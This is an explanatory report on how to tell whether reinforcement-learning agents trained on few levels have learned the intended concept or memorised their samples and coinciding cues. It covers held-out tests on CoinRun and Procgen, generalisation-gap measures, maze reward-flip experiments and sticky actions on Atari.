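# Telling a learned concept from memorised samples in reinforcement-learning agents trained on small training sets

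## What a reinforcement-learning agent can take from a small training set

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from reward, a number that measures how well it has done. Engineers use it to train programs that play Go and video games, controllers for robots, and language models that solve mathematics problems. Such a system can earn full reward on every training case and still fail on a new case of the same task. The training score is the same whether the system memorised the cases, picked up a feature that happened to accompany the correct answer, or learned what its designer intended. The risk of failing on new cases is greatest when the training set is small.

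### Agents, episodes and levels

An agent is the system that learns. At each step it receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a button. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work described here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to choose actions that bring more reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

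Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a task of this kind from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. The agent observes a colour image of the screen and acts by pressing button combinations, of which only eight are essential. It earns reward as the character moves right, up to 9,000 at the end of the level, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. An episode ends when the character finishes the level or loses a life, or after about five minutes of play.

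A level is one fixed instance of the environment, such as one maze layout. Human designers made the Sonic levels, but in many research environments a program generates levels from a number called a random seed. The same seed always gives the same level. This method, called procedural generation, can supply unlimited new levels. In this report, a training sample is a unit that an agent could memorise whole, such as a level, a picture or a mathematics problem. Held-out samples are those the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing.

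### Why frames are the wrong thing to count

Reinforcement learning can generate a large amount of data from a small training set. For years, the standard training run on an Atari game lasted 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Yet the game always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

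The number of times an agent repeats each training level can be estimated for CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained every agent for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels were in its training set. OpenAI's blog post on the same experiment, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, puts the number of visits to each level at thousands to millions. But the post also gives a total of roughly two million episodes, which implies fewer visits, about 20,000 per level for a set of 100 levels and about 125 per level for a set of 16,000.

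An agent can overfit to a single level even though the level can look different at every step. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of states reachable from one seed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Three actions and 20 steps already allow about 3.5 billion action sequences. Yet in several tasks, their agents trained on only one seed did worse on new seeds than on the training seed. The frames of one level share the same layout, so a policy can do well on that level by storing a good route through it. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that consecutive states are correlated, so the effective data set is smaller than the amount of training suggests.

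Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could memorise their training mazes. The agents had to collect objects with positive reward and avoid objects with negative reward. In one version, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. Each maze's seed fixed the flips, so the rewards in that maze were the same every time. Agents could not learn a general rule about which objects to collect, because an object that was good in one maze was equally likely to be good or bad in another. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still reached an average reward of 2.0 out of a possible 2.1 by memorising them. On held-out mazes with normal rewards, they scored slightly below zero.

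Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also built a task in which the agent starts at the centre of a masked image, uncovers it patch by patch, and guesses what it shows. One image produces many partly uncovered views, but they counted it as one seed. For a language model, the equivalent of that image is a single problem, for which the model may write thousands of different attempted solutions.

### Twenty pictures and three policies

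Suppose an agent stands at a fork with a picture in front of it. It must go left if the picture shows a chair and right if it shows anything else. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one. The training set has ten pictures of chairs in a blue room and ten of other things in a yellow room. The agent may see these pictures from many distances and angles, for millions of frames, but it has only 20 training samples. After training, it turns correctly every time.

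A policy can get this perfect score by acting as a lookup table. It identifies which of the 20 pictures is in view and gives the answer stored for that picture. This is memorisation, which means success that depends on recognising particular training samples and does not carry over to new ones.

A policy that goes left when the background is blue and right when it is yellow scores just as well in training as one that follows the designer's intended rule. Any feature of the observation that a policy uses to choose its action is a cue. Background colour is a coinciding cue because it predicted the correct action throughout training but was not part of what the designer intended the agent to learn.

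The designer intended the agent to go left for chairs. This rule is the concept, and it also gives the correct action on new samples. A policy that has learned the concept goes left for chairs in any room.

New pictures separate the policies, provided that some of them break the link between object and background:

| Policy | The 20 training pictures | New pictures, usual backgrounds | New pictures, backgrounds switched |
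|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% correct | about 50% | about 50% |
| Background colour | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Concept | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that follows colour scores zero on switched backgrounds, which is worse than guessing, because it makes the wrong turn every time. The 50% for the lookup table is an idealisation, because a neural network holds no literal table. It always produces some action, even for a picture unlike any in its training set, and that action depends on which training pictures the network treats as similar. If the similarity rests mostly on colour, a memorising agent will behave like a colour-following one on new pictures.

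Twenty answers can fit many different rules. A two-valued feature unrelated to the object, such as whether the top left corner is light or dark, can match every answer by chance. If both values are equally likely, the probability of a match in either direction is 1 in 16 for five pictures and about 1 in 524,000 for 20. A photograph has a great many such features, so some will almost certainly match with five pictures. Accidental matches are rarer with 20, but the blue room matched because of how someone collected the pictures, not by chance, so adding 20,000 more from the same two rooms would not remove the match.

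Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a network can learn in much the same way. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Others, which they call shortcuts, also work on that new data but fail when conditions change. The intended solution still works after the change. Their example comes from image classification and involves no reward. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both rules fitted every training image, so nothing in those images identified shape as the intended rule.

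The designer's intention therefore determines which rule is the concept, and that intention is not in the data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour. The pictures with switched backgrounds are distinguishing samples in this sense.

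Trained agents show both kinds of failure. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that drone-racing agents trained on a single track appeared to settle on one high-reward sequence of states and actions. Adding a gate along the path such an agent already flew made it crash. On a different track, another agent turned the wrong way through the first gate, making the turn its training track had required.

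Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on 47 Sonic levels responded to cues that coincide with progress. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the on-screen timer, clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. An agent shown only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one shown the whole screen. When the experimenters blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, against a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The timer can also help an agent memorise a level, because the time can stand in for the agent's position along a familiar route.

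### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of how far success fails to carry over is the generalisation gap, the average score on the training samples minus the average score on held-out samples:

Gap(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ R(π, xᵢ) − (1/M) · Σⱼ R(π, yⱼ)

Here π is the policy, fixed at the end of training. The training samples are x₁ to x_N, with N = 20 in the picture example, and the held-out samples are y₁ to y_M. R(π, x) is the policy's total reward in an episode on sample x, averaged over any randomness in the environment or in the policy's choices. Σ denotes the sum of these rewards over all the samples in the set. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau use a formula of this form, with M fixed at 100.

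The lookup table has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the concept has a gap of 0. The colour rule also has a gap of 0 if the held-out pictures come from the same two rooms, but its gap rises to 1 if the backgrounds are switched. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenter chose the held-out samples.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the gap between training and held-out scores alongside the held-out score, never instead of it. They warn that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly on both sets, and that the size of the gap may mean little if rewards are not comparable between the sets.

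### Mixtures

A network can combine policies from the table. It might recognise most chairs as chairs and memorise the two odd ones, a beanbag and a throne. Or it might go by the object in 40% of pictures and by the background in the rest. It would then score 100% on new pictures with the usual backgrounds and 40% on pictures with switched backgrounds.

Song and colleagues give a case in which the mixture is exact. The agent must control a simple linear system whose state is a list of numbers s, and the best action is P·s for a certain fixed matrix P. The agent does not see s directly. It sees two encodings of it side by side, one that is the same in every level and one that a different random matrix scrambles in each level. If there is only one training level, the agent can recover the best action from either encoding, or from a blend:

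action = α · (P·s, decoded from the general part) + (1 − α) · (P·s, decoded from the level-specific part)

Both brackets equal P·s on the training level, so the policy chooses the correct action whatever α is, and training reward does not depend on α. On a new level the scrambling changes, so the second bracket is wrong and only a policy with α = 1 is still optimal. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network, cannot remove the level-specific part that the random starting weights introduce. Real agents are not linear, but the example shows why there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether an agent has memorised its training levels.

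In the maze experiments, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also flipped each object's reward with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, so most objects kept their usual value and a minority became exceptions specific to one maze. The scores below are for agents with two types of network, trained on 1,000 mazes. Held-out mazes always had normal rewards.

| Chance of a flipped reward in training | Training score | Held-out score, fully connected network | Held-out score, convolutional network |
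|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The same network must have learned something about both the general values of the objects and the particular mazes it trained on. With only the general values, it could hardly have reached 2.0 on the mazes with one flip in five, since it would have kept walking into the exceptions. If it had only memorised its training mazes, it would not have scored about 1 on new ones, where random movement brings a negative score.

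The mix of learned concept and memorised samples can also shift during training. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained an agent on a single seed to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. Early on, the agent found a simple policy that did slightly better on held-out seeds. It then fitted the training seed more closely, and its held-out score fell.

### How researchers came to see the problem

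Until about 2018, most of the field scored agents on the same levels they had trained on. Reinforcement learning grew up around the question of how an agent can keep improving in the environment it is in, so the training score was the result of interest. In a 2017 paper aimed at improving evaluation on Atari games, Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, with no separate test phase. Researchers sometimes divided the games into a training set and a test set, but they did this to choose the learning algorithm's settings. The agent still trained on each test game before being scored on it.

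An agent can score well by replaying a fixed sequence of actions, so a high score is not necessarily evidence of skill at the game. Machado and colleagues discussed an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it. In earlier tests, it had outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Nichol and colleagues later ran a similar script on Sonic. It ignored the screen and replayed the actions that had earned the most reward, averaging 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for a standard learning algorithm trained from scratch on each level.

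Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues credit Whiteson and colleagues with proposing separate training and test environments in 2011. In 2018 several researchers criticised the practice of testing agents on the environments they had trained on. In February Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, repeated a joke that deep reinforcement learning was popular because it was the only area of machine learning where one could respectably train on the test set. Nichol and colleagues made the same complaint in April and divided 58 Sonic levels into 47 for training and 11 for testing, though their rules let an agent keep learning for a million timesteps on each test level. The maze study also appeared in April, and the paper by Zhang, Ballas and Pineau followed in June.

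*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents struggled to generalise from only 47 levels and that progress was hard to measure. CoinRun, first released in December 2018, avoided the shortage by generating its levels, but agents overfitted even to training sets of several thousand. The 2019 paper extended this approach to a suite of games called Procgen. Kirk and colleagues describe Procgen's standard protocol as 25 million training steps on 200 fixed levels, followed by a test on the full range of levels with no further learning.

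Kirk and colleagues found in 2021 that much research still tested policies in the exact environment they had trained in. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) write in *Stack more levels* that much of the field still evaluates agents that overfit to a small set of levels.

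## Testing on held-out levels as the training set grows

The most direct test for memorisation is to run a trained agent on levels that were not in its training set. A single training set gives one generalisation gap, the difference between the agent's scores on training levels and held-out levels. Repeating the experiment with larger training sets gives a curve for each of these scores. The training-set size at which the curves meet is the number of levels the agent needs to perform as well on held-out levels as on training levels.

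### The procedure

1. Write a level generator. Almost every level should be solvable, because an impossible test level lowers the held-out score for reasons unrelated to learning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* puts the solvable share above 99% in every Procgen game.
2. Draw one set of seeds for training and a separate set for testing.
3. Compare the layouts that the two sets produce, and discard any test level whose layout also occurs in training.
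4. Train a new agent on each of several training sets, from small to large, for the same number of steps.
5. Stop all learning and score each agent on its training levels and on the test levels in the same way.
6. Draw fresh training sets of the same sizes and repeat.

Procgen users usually split levels by seed number. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes training on levels 0 to 199 of each game and testing on levels from 200 upward. The standard Procgen test range includes the training levels, but *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves them out. Excluding the training levels hardly matters when there are many seeds. CoinRun had 2³² seeds, so a random test seed would be one of 200 training seeds about once in 21 million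 draws.

Different seeds can produce the same layout, so the third step compares layouts rather than seeds. If a generator can make K equally likely layouts and the training set has N levels, the chance that a test level repeats a training layout is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N, or roughly N/K when N is much smaller than K. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, estimate that their generators for four arcade games can make about 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. With 10⁸ layouts and 100,000 training levels, about one test level in a thousand would repeat a training layout.

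Repeats between training and test levels are a much bigger problem with small mazes. A three-by-three grid allows at most 192 mazes without loops. Cobbe and colleagues built a maze task, RandomMazes, with sizes spread evenly from 3 to 25, so a training set of 16,000 contains about 700 mazes of the smallest size. Those 700 would include nearly every possible arrangement of walls, so a "new" maze of this size may differ from a training maze only in the position of the agent or the goal. In Procgen, the generator also varies backgrounds and textures, so comparing screen images would miss many such repeats. It is better to compare the positions of walls and objects.

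Using more test levels makes the held-out score more precise. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each CoinRun score over 10,000 episodes. For an agent that completes 67% of new levels, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. With 100 test levels it would be nearly five points. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared two network designs on one Procgen game using three random draws from the same pool of 100 test levels. The agents were the same each time, but the p-value for the difference in held-out score, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

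Repeating the experiment with different training levels matters most when the training set is small, because a few levels can be a lucky or unlucky choice. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained agents on one or two of the five hand-made levels in each of several games. In a game modelled on *Zelda*, where the player must carry a key to a door, agents trained on the first two levels learned poorly and never won. The second level has three types of enemy that move at different speeds, and the agents could not learn to handle so many at once. The first and fourth levels were the only pair that produced agents able to complete levels consistently. An experimenter who had tried only one pair would have mistaken the effect of the level choice for a property of the algorithm.

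### CoinRun

In CoinRun the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles, some of them moving, lie between the two, and touching one kills the character. Only the coin brings reward, so the average score is the percentage of levels completed. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character, with two small squares in a corner that show its speed.

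Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent drew a new level for every episode and met about two million in all. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, for each of two networks. The simpler network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. The other, called IMPALA-CNN, was deeper. Some of the results, in percentages of levels completed, were:

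| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 100 training levels, both agents completed almost all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The deeper network did no better than the simple one at this size, although Cobbe and colleagues write that it did better on new levels across all training sets. With 500 levels, it completed 80% of new levels, against 71% for the simple network. With 4,000, its success rate was under two percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the simple network's was almost 12 points lower. The number of levels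 needed to prevent overfitting therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

The simple network's gap between training and held-out scores shrank by 31 points as the training set grew from 100 to 16,000 levels. About 21 of those points came from better scores on held-out levels, and the other 10 came from worse training scores. The change in the gap therefore overstates the improvement on held-out levels by about half.

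The agent trained on 100 levels completed 67% of new ones, but comparing it with a blind policy suggests that it had learned only a little it could use there beyond moving right and jumping. The Procgen paper reports that a policy trained with the screen masked scored 5 out of a possible 10 on Procgen's version of CoinRun, so it reached the coin in about half the levels without seeing anything. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the game differ. Even the 98% at the bottom of the table doesn't show whether the agent has learned to seek the coin or only to run right, because the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end.

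### Mazes and the other Procgen games

Agents needed far more training levels to generalise in RandomMazes than in CoinRun. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. Cobbe and colleagues also used the deeper network for this game, adding a memory component so that the agent could track where it had been. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of those mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes, the figures were 99.2% and 87.5%. It took around 64,000 mazes to nearly close the gap, with figures of 98.6% and 97.7%. In CoinRun, the same kind of image network had brought the gap below one point with 8,000 levels.

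The Procgen experiments extended the method to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps for each agent. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some games took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Because the full experiment needs so much computation, the Procgen paper recommends a single training set of 500 levels for routine comparisons on the hard setting. This is near the size where agents begin to generalise. The usual 200 levels are for the easy setting, which needs less computation. These sizes are meant to expose overfitting, so an ordinary agent should show a gap on the standard Procgen test.

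The same paper includes an experiment that imitates older benchmarks such as Atari. Agents always began on the same first level and moved on to the next only after completing the current one, so the sequence never changed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the order of the levels then showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

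### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

One would expect training scores to fall as the training set grows, since there is more to fit, and in ordinary supervised learning they usually do. In many Procgen games they fall at first and then rise. The clearest figures come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which several coins lie scattered across a larger level and monsters patrol between them. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps:

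| Training levels | Training score | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

All the agents had the same training budget, so each added level left fewer visits for the rest. An agent that memorises routes does worse with fewer visits per level, which fits the fall from 14.0 to 10.4. If an agent has learned something general, practice on one level also improves its play on the others. With enough levels, this improvement outweighs the loss from fewer visits to each level.

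Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of many difficulties, and an untrained agent can earn some reward on the easy ones. The skills it learns there let it reach rewards on harder levels that it would never have found by trying actions at random. In each of eight Procgen games, the designers picked one especially hard level and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average score was zero in all eight games.

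Justesen and colleagues built an explicit curriculum using generators that take a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, with a new level for every training episode. In one version, the setting starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, a game based on *Frogger*, agents trained this way won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty after 40 million steps, while agents trained only on the hardest levels won none. The method did not help in a game based on *Boulder Dash*, where agents stalled at a difficulty of about 0.2 and ended up worse on hard levels than agents trained on hard levels from the start.

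A training score that rises with the number of levels is itself evidence against pure memorisation, since a lookup table's entry for one level is no help on another. But the rise depends on how long the agents train. The CoinRun-Platforms agents were still learning after two billion steps, and with unlimited levels the score settled at about 20 after roughly six billion. With more training, the agents with 1,600 levels might have memorised more of them, and the dip in the middle of the table might have been shallower.

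### How the number depends on the task

In some tasks, an agent can learn to generalise from only a handful of levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau varied the number of training seeds in several standard control problems and tested each agent on 100 new seeds. The seed in these problems sets little more than the starting position or the location of a target. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a given height, about 10 training seeds were enough. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it did not overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but it did when it received images of the same scene.

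In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, agents needed about five training seeds to generalise to new ones. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The average score on new seeds rose from −101 after training on one seed to −75 after two and −53 after five, then barely changed, reaching −50 with 100. In the version with five boxes, agents overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

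Uncovering a hidden picture patch by patch required even more training data. After training on 10,000 images, agents still did worse on held-out images than on training images, for both handwritten digits and small photographs. The gap was smaller when the agent received the whole image at once. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau suggest that simulators are easier because they contain little noise and few accidental patterns, unlike natural images. The number of training seeds needed also depended on what the network had to learn. Training agents to predict the next state and reward as well made them overfit in Reacher, a task of moving an arm to a target, where they had previously generalised well.

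These counts don't show how many levels are enough in general. Five seeds can cover the useful variation when only the position of one box changes, but 10,000 mazes can leave most of the variation unseen. An experimenter with a new task has to measure the curve, or at least two or three points on it.

### Procgen measurements since 2025

Network design has improved since the first Procgen results. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed one step in IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network from the CoinRun experiment. The original network passes on every value in its final feature maps, which record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The new version passes on only the average of each map, which discards most information about absolute position that a network can use to recognise particular levels. Across all 16 games, with 200 training levels per game, the largest version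 scored 17% higher on unseen levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. On the easy setting, the two networks' scores were much closer on the training levels than on the unseen ones. The level counts from 2019 therefore depend on the networks used at the time as well as on the games.

The more awkward recent finding concerns what the gap means. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared their scores with those of a policy that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. Most of the agents trained for 8 million steps, fewer than the usual 25 million, and three games also had a longer run. Five of the results were:

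| Game | Training steps | Training levels | New levels | Random play on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 25 million | 30.0 | 27.9 | 1.7 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.9 | 21.0 | −2.7 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 8 million | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| CoinRun | 8 million | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

In Heist, the player collects coloured keys in a maze to open the locks around a gem. The reward is 10 for taking the gem and 0 otherwise. The agents took the gem in 69% of training levels and 30% of new ones, while random play managed about 32%. Training on 200 levels therefore gave them no measurable advantage on new levels, so by the definition used here their improvement was memorisation. FruitBot has a larger gap between training and new levels than Heist (5.9 points against 3.9), but its agents still played new levels far better than chance, so ranking the two games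 by gap alone would put them in the wrong order.

In CoinRun the gap was zero because the agents had not learned much on either set. Their score of 5.7 is better than random play but close to the 5 that a blind policy can reach. Keshari acknowledges that random play is a weak baseline. The blind policy is a more demanding one when its score is available.

FruitBot agents seem to have overfitted more with longer training. Their training score rose from 24.1 in the 8-million-step runs to 26.9 in the 25-million-step runs, while their score on new levels fell from 22.9 to 21.0. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time may not be the only cause.

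The method of choosing actions during the test can greatly change an agent's score. The policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the agents in the table scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 when they always took the most probable action, which is worse than random play. One possible reason is that an agent whose action probabilities are close together gets stuck repeating a failing move if it always takes the most probable one, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. Of twelve published Procgen code bases, eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions from the policy. In nine of them, the code that runs the test does not set this explicitly. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions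 of the policy. Keshari recommends stating how actions are chosen, fixing the random draw of levels, choosing the statistical tests beforehand and reporting the score of random play on both sets of levels.

### Levels from outside the training distribution

All the held-out levels so far came from the generator that made the training levels, so they have the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of level with the same frequencies. A high score on them rules out memorisation of individual levels as the main explanation, but the agent could still rely on a regularity that every level shares, as with new pictures from the same two rooms.

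Levels from another source can break such regularities, but failure on them is harder to interpret. The new levels may be harder, require a skill that training didn't, or hide information that any policy would need. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added random noise to what their Thrower agents observed. The scores of agents trained on 100 seeds fell from −50 to −94, almost as low as the −99 of an agent trained on one seed and tested without noise. The agents trained on 100 seeds had not memorised them, and part of the fall may be because noisy observations reveal so little. Changing one known property at a time makes the result easier to interpret. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with grid worlds, training at one difficulty setting and testing at others.

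Justesen and colleagues showed that agents can overfit to a level generator even when they never see the same level twice. In *Frogs*, agents that won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty won none of the game's five human-designed levels. In *Zelda*, agents trained with a rising difficulty setting scored 4.5 out of a possible 6.9 on hard generated levels after 100 million steps, but between 0.9 and 3.7 on the five human-designed levels, where the maximum was 8 or 10.

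In *Zelda*, agents trained on four of the human-designed levels scored 1.9 on the fifth, while agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored at most 1.0 on it. A single test level is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a few human-designed levels can prepare an agent for another one better than unlimited generated levels can. Four levels were still far too few to learn the game, since the agents trained on them scored about 7 or 8 on those same levels.

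To compare the human-designed levels with generated ones, the researchers generated 1,000 hard levels per game and reduced each level to two coordinates. In *Boulder Dash*, all five human-designed levels were far from the generated ones. In *Frogs*, one human-designed level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were close to a group of generated levels, but the agents failed on them too. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why. Levels that are close together on such a map may still differ in whatever the policy depends on.

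Transfer to human-designed levels was much better in Solarfox, a game of collecting gems while dodging bullets. The agent earned 63% of the maximum on hard generated levels and 45% to 76% on human-designed ones, although this result comes from a single training run.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, ran a larger test of the same kind with a simulated robot that finds its way using a laser scanner. They wrote four map generators, trained a policy on each and a fifth policy on all four, and tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. Training switched to new random maps every million steps. The percentages of successful runs, averaged over three training runs, were:

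| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular passages | Tiled layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Irregular passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiled layouts | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles would have scored 99.5% on an ordinary held-out test, but it crashed in almost every maze run. It had learned a real skill, but only for the open spaces its generator made. With the same number of training steps, the policy trained on all four generators matched or nearly matched each policy trained on a single generator, even on that generator's maps.

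The table also shows why a gap between two generators needs a reference point. The maze policy scored about 10 points higher on open maps with scattered obstacles than on its own mazes, which makes the gap negative. But open maps are easier, and the maze policy still generalised to them imperfectly. A policy trained on open maps succeeds on them 99.5% of the time, 15 points more than the maze policy.

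Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have begun to plot similar curves against the number of problem generators in the training set. In *RLVE* (2025), each generator, called an environment, is a program that writes problems of one type and checks the answers. *RLVE* trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on problems from 50 others. Larger collections gave better results for every model. Each collection contained all the smaller ones and was drawn only once, so the lower end of the curve depends heavily on which environments were chosen first.

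Adding environments usually also adds problems, and either could explain such a gain. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates the two by holding the number of problems at 20,000. Spreading them over four types of programming task rather than one improved the model's results on out-of-domain mathematics tests. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from the first increase than from the second. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if each added environment helped equally.

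## What tests on the training levels can and cannot show

Some games, such as Atari games, have a fixed set of levels and no generator, so there are no new levels to test on. For these games, researchers have used two kinds of test that need only the training levels. They disturb the agent while it plays and see whether its score drops, or they scramble the rewards and see how much the network can store when there is no rule to learn.

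### How the Brute plays Atari

Researchers introduced the disturbances partly because of methods like the Brute, the search algorithm that beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues describe how it works. The program builds a tree of all the action sequences it has tried, each beginning at the start of the game. For every point h in the tree and every action a it has tried there, it stores the best total reward it has found so far. When an episode ends, it works backwards along the sequence it has just played and updates each of these values:

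value(h, a) = reward for a + γ · (highest value of any action at the next point)

The discount γ can make later rewards count for less. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the program's best path contains only moves it has already made. In the next episode, it follows that path again, with an occasional random action in case there is a better one.

The game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always have the same result, and one trial of each action is enough. The tree also records what appeared on the screen, but the actions already determine that, so the Brute would play just as well without seeing the screen, as long as it still received the score.

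### Random starts and sticky actions

Some testers vary the start of the game to try to stop an agent from replaying a stored sequence. They make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps or drop it into the middle of a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues note that everything after the start remains deterministic and that methods like the Brute still do well, perhaps because they can store a separate sequence for each start. Waiting has no effect in some games, such as *Freeway*. Starting from human play also makes scores hard to compare, since an agent that enters a game of *Pong* late can no longer earn the full 21 points.

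Machado and colleagues therefore proposed sticky actions, which disturb the whole episode. At each step, the game may ignore the agent's new choice and use its previous one:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς
Aₜ = aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

Here aₜ is the action the agent chooses at step t, Aₜ is the action the game carries out, and ς is the stickiness, set to 0.25. Suppose a stored sequence changes action 20 times. Each change happens on time with probability 0.75, so the whole sequence plays out exactly as stored with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

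They trained the Brute and DQN, a standard deep-learning method, on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The average scores over the last 100 training episodes were:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
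| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

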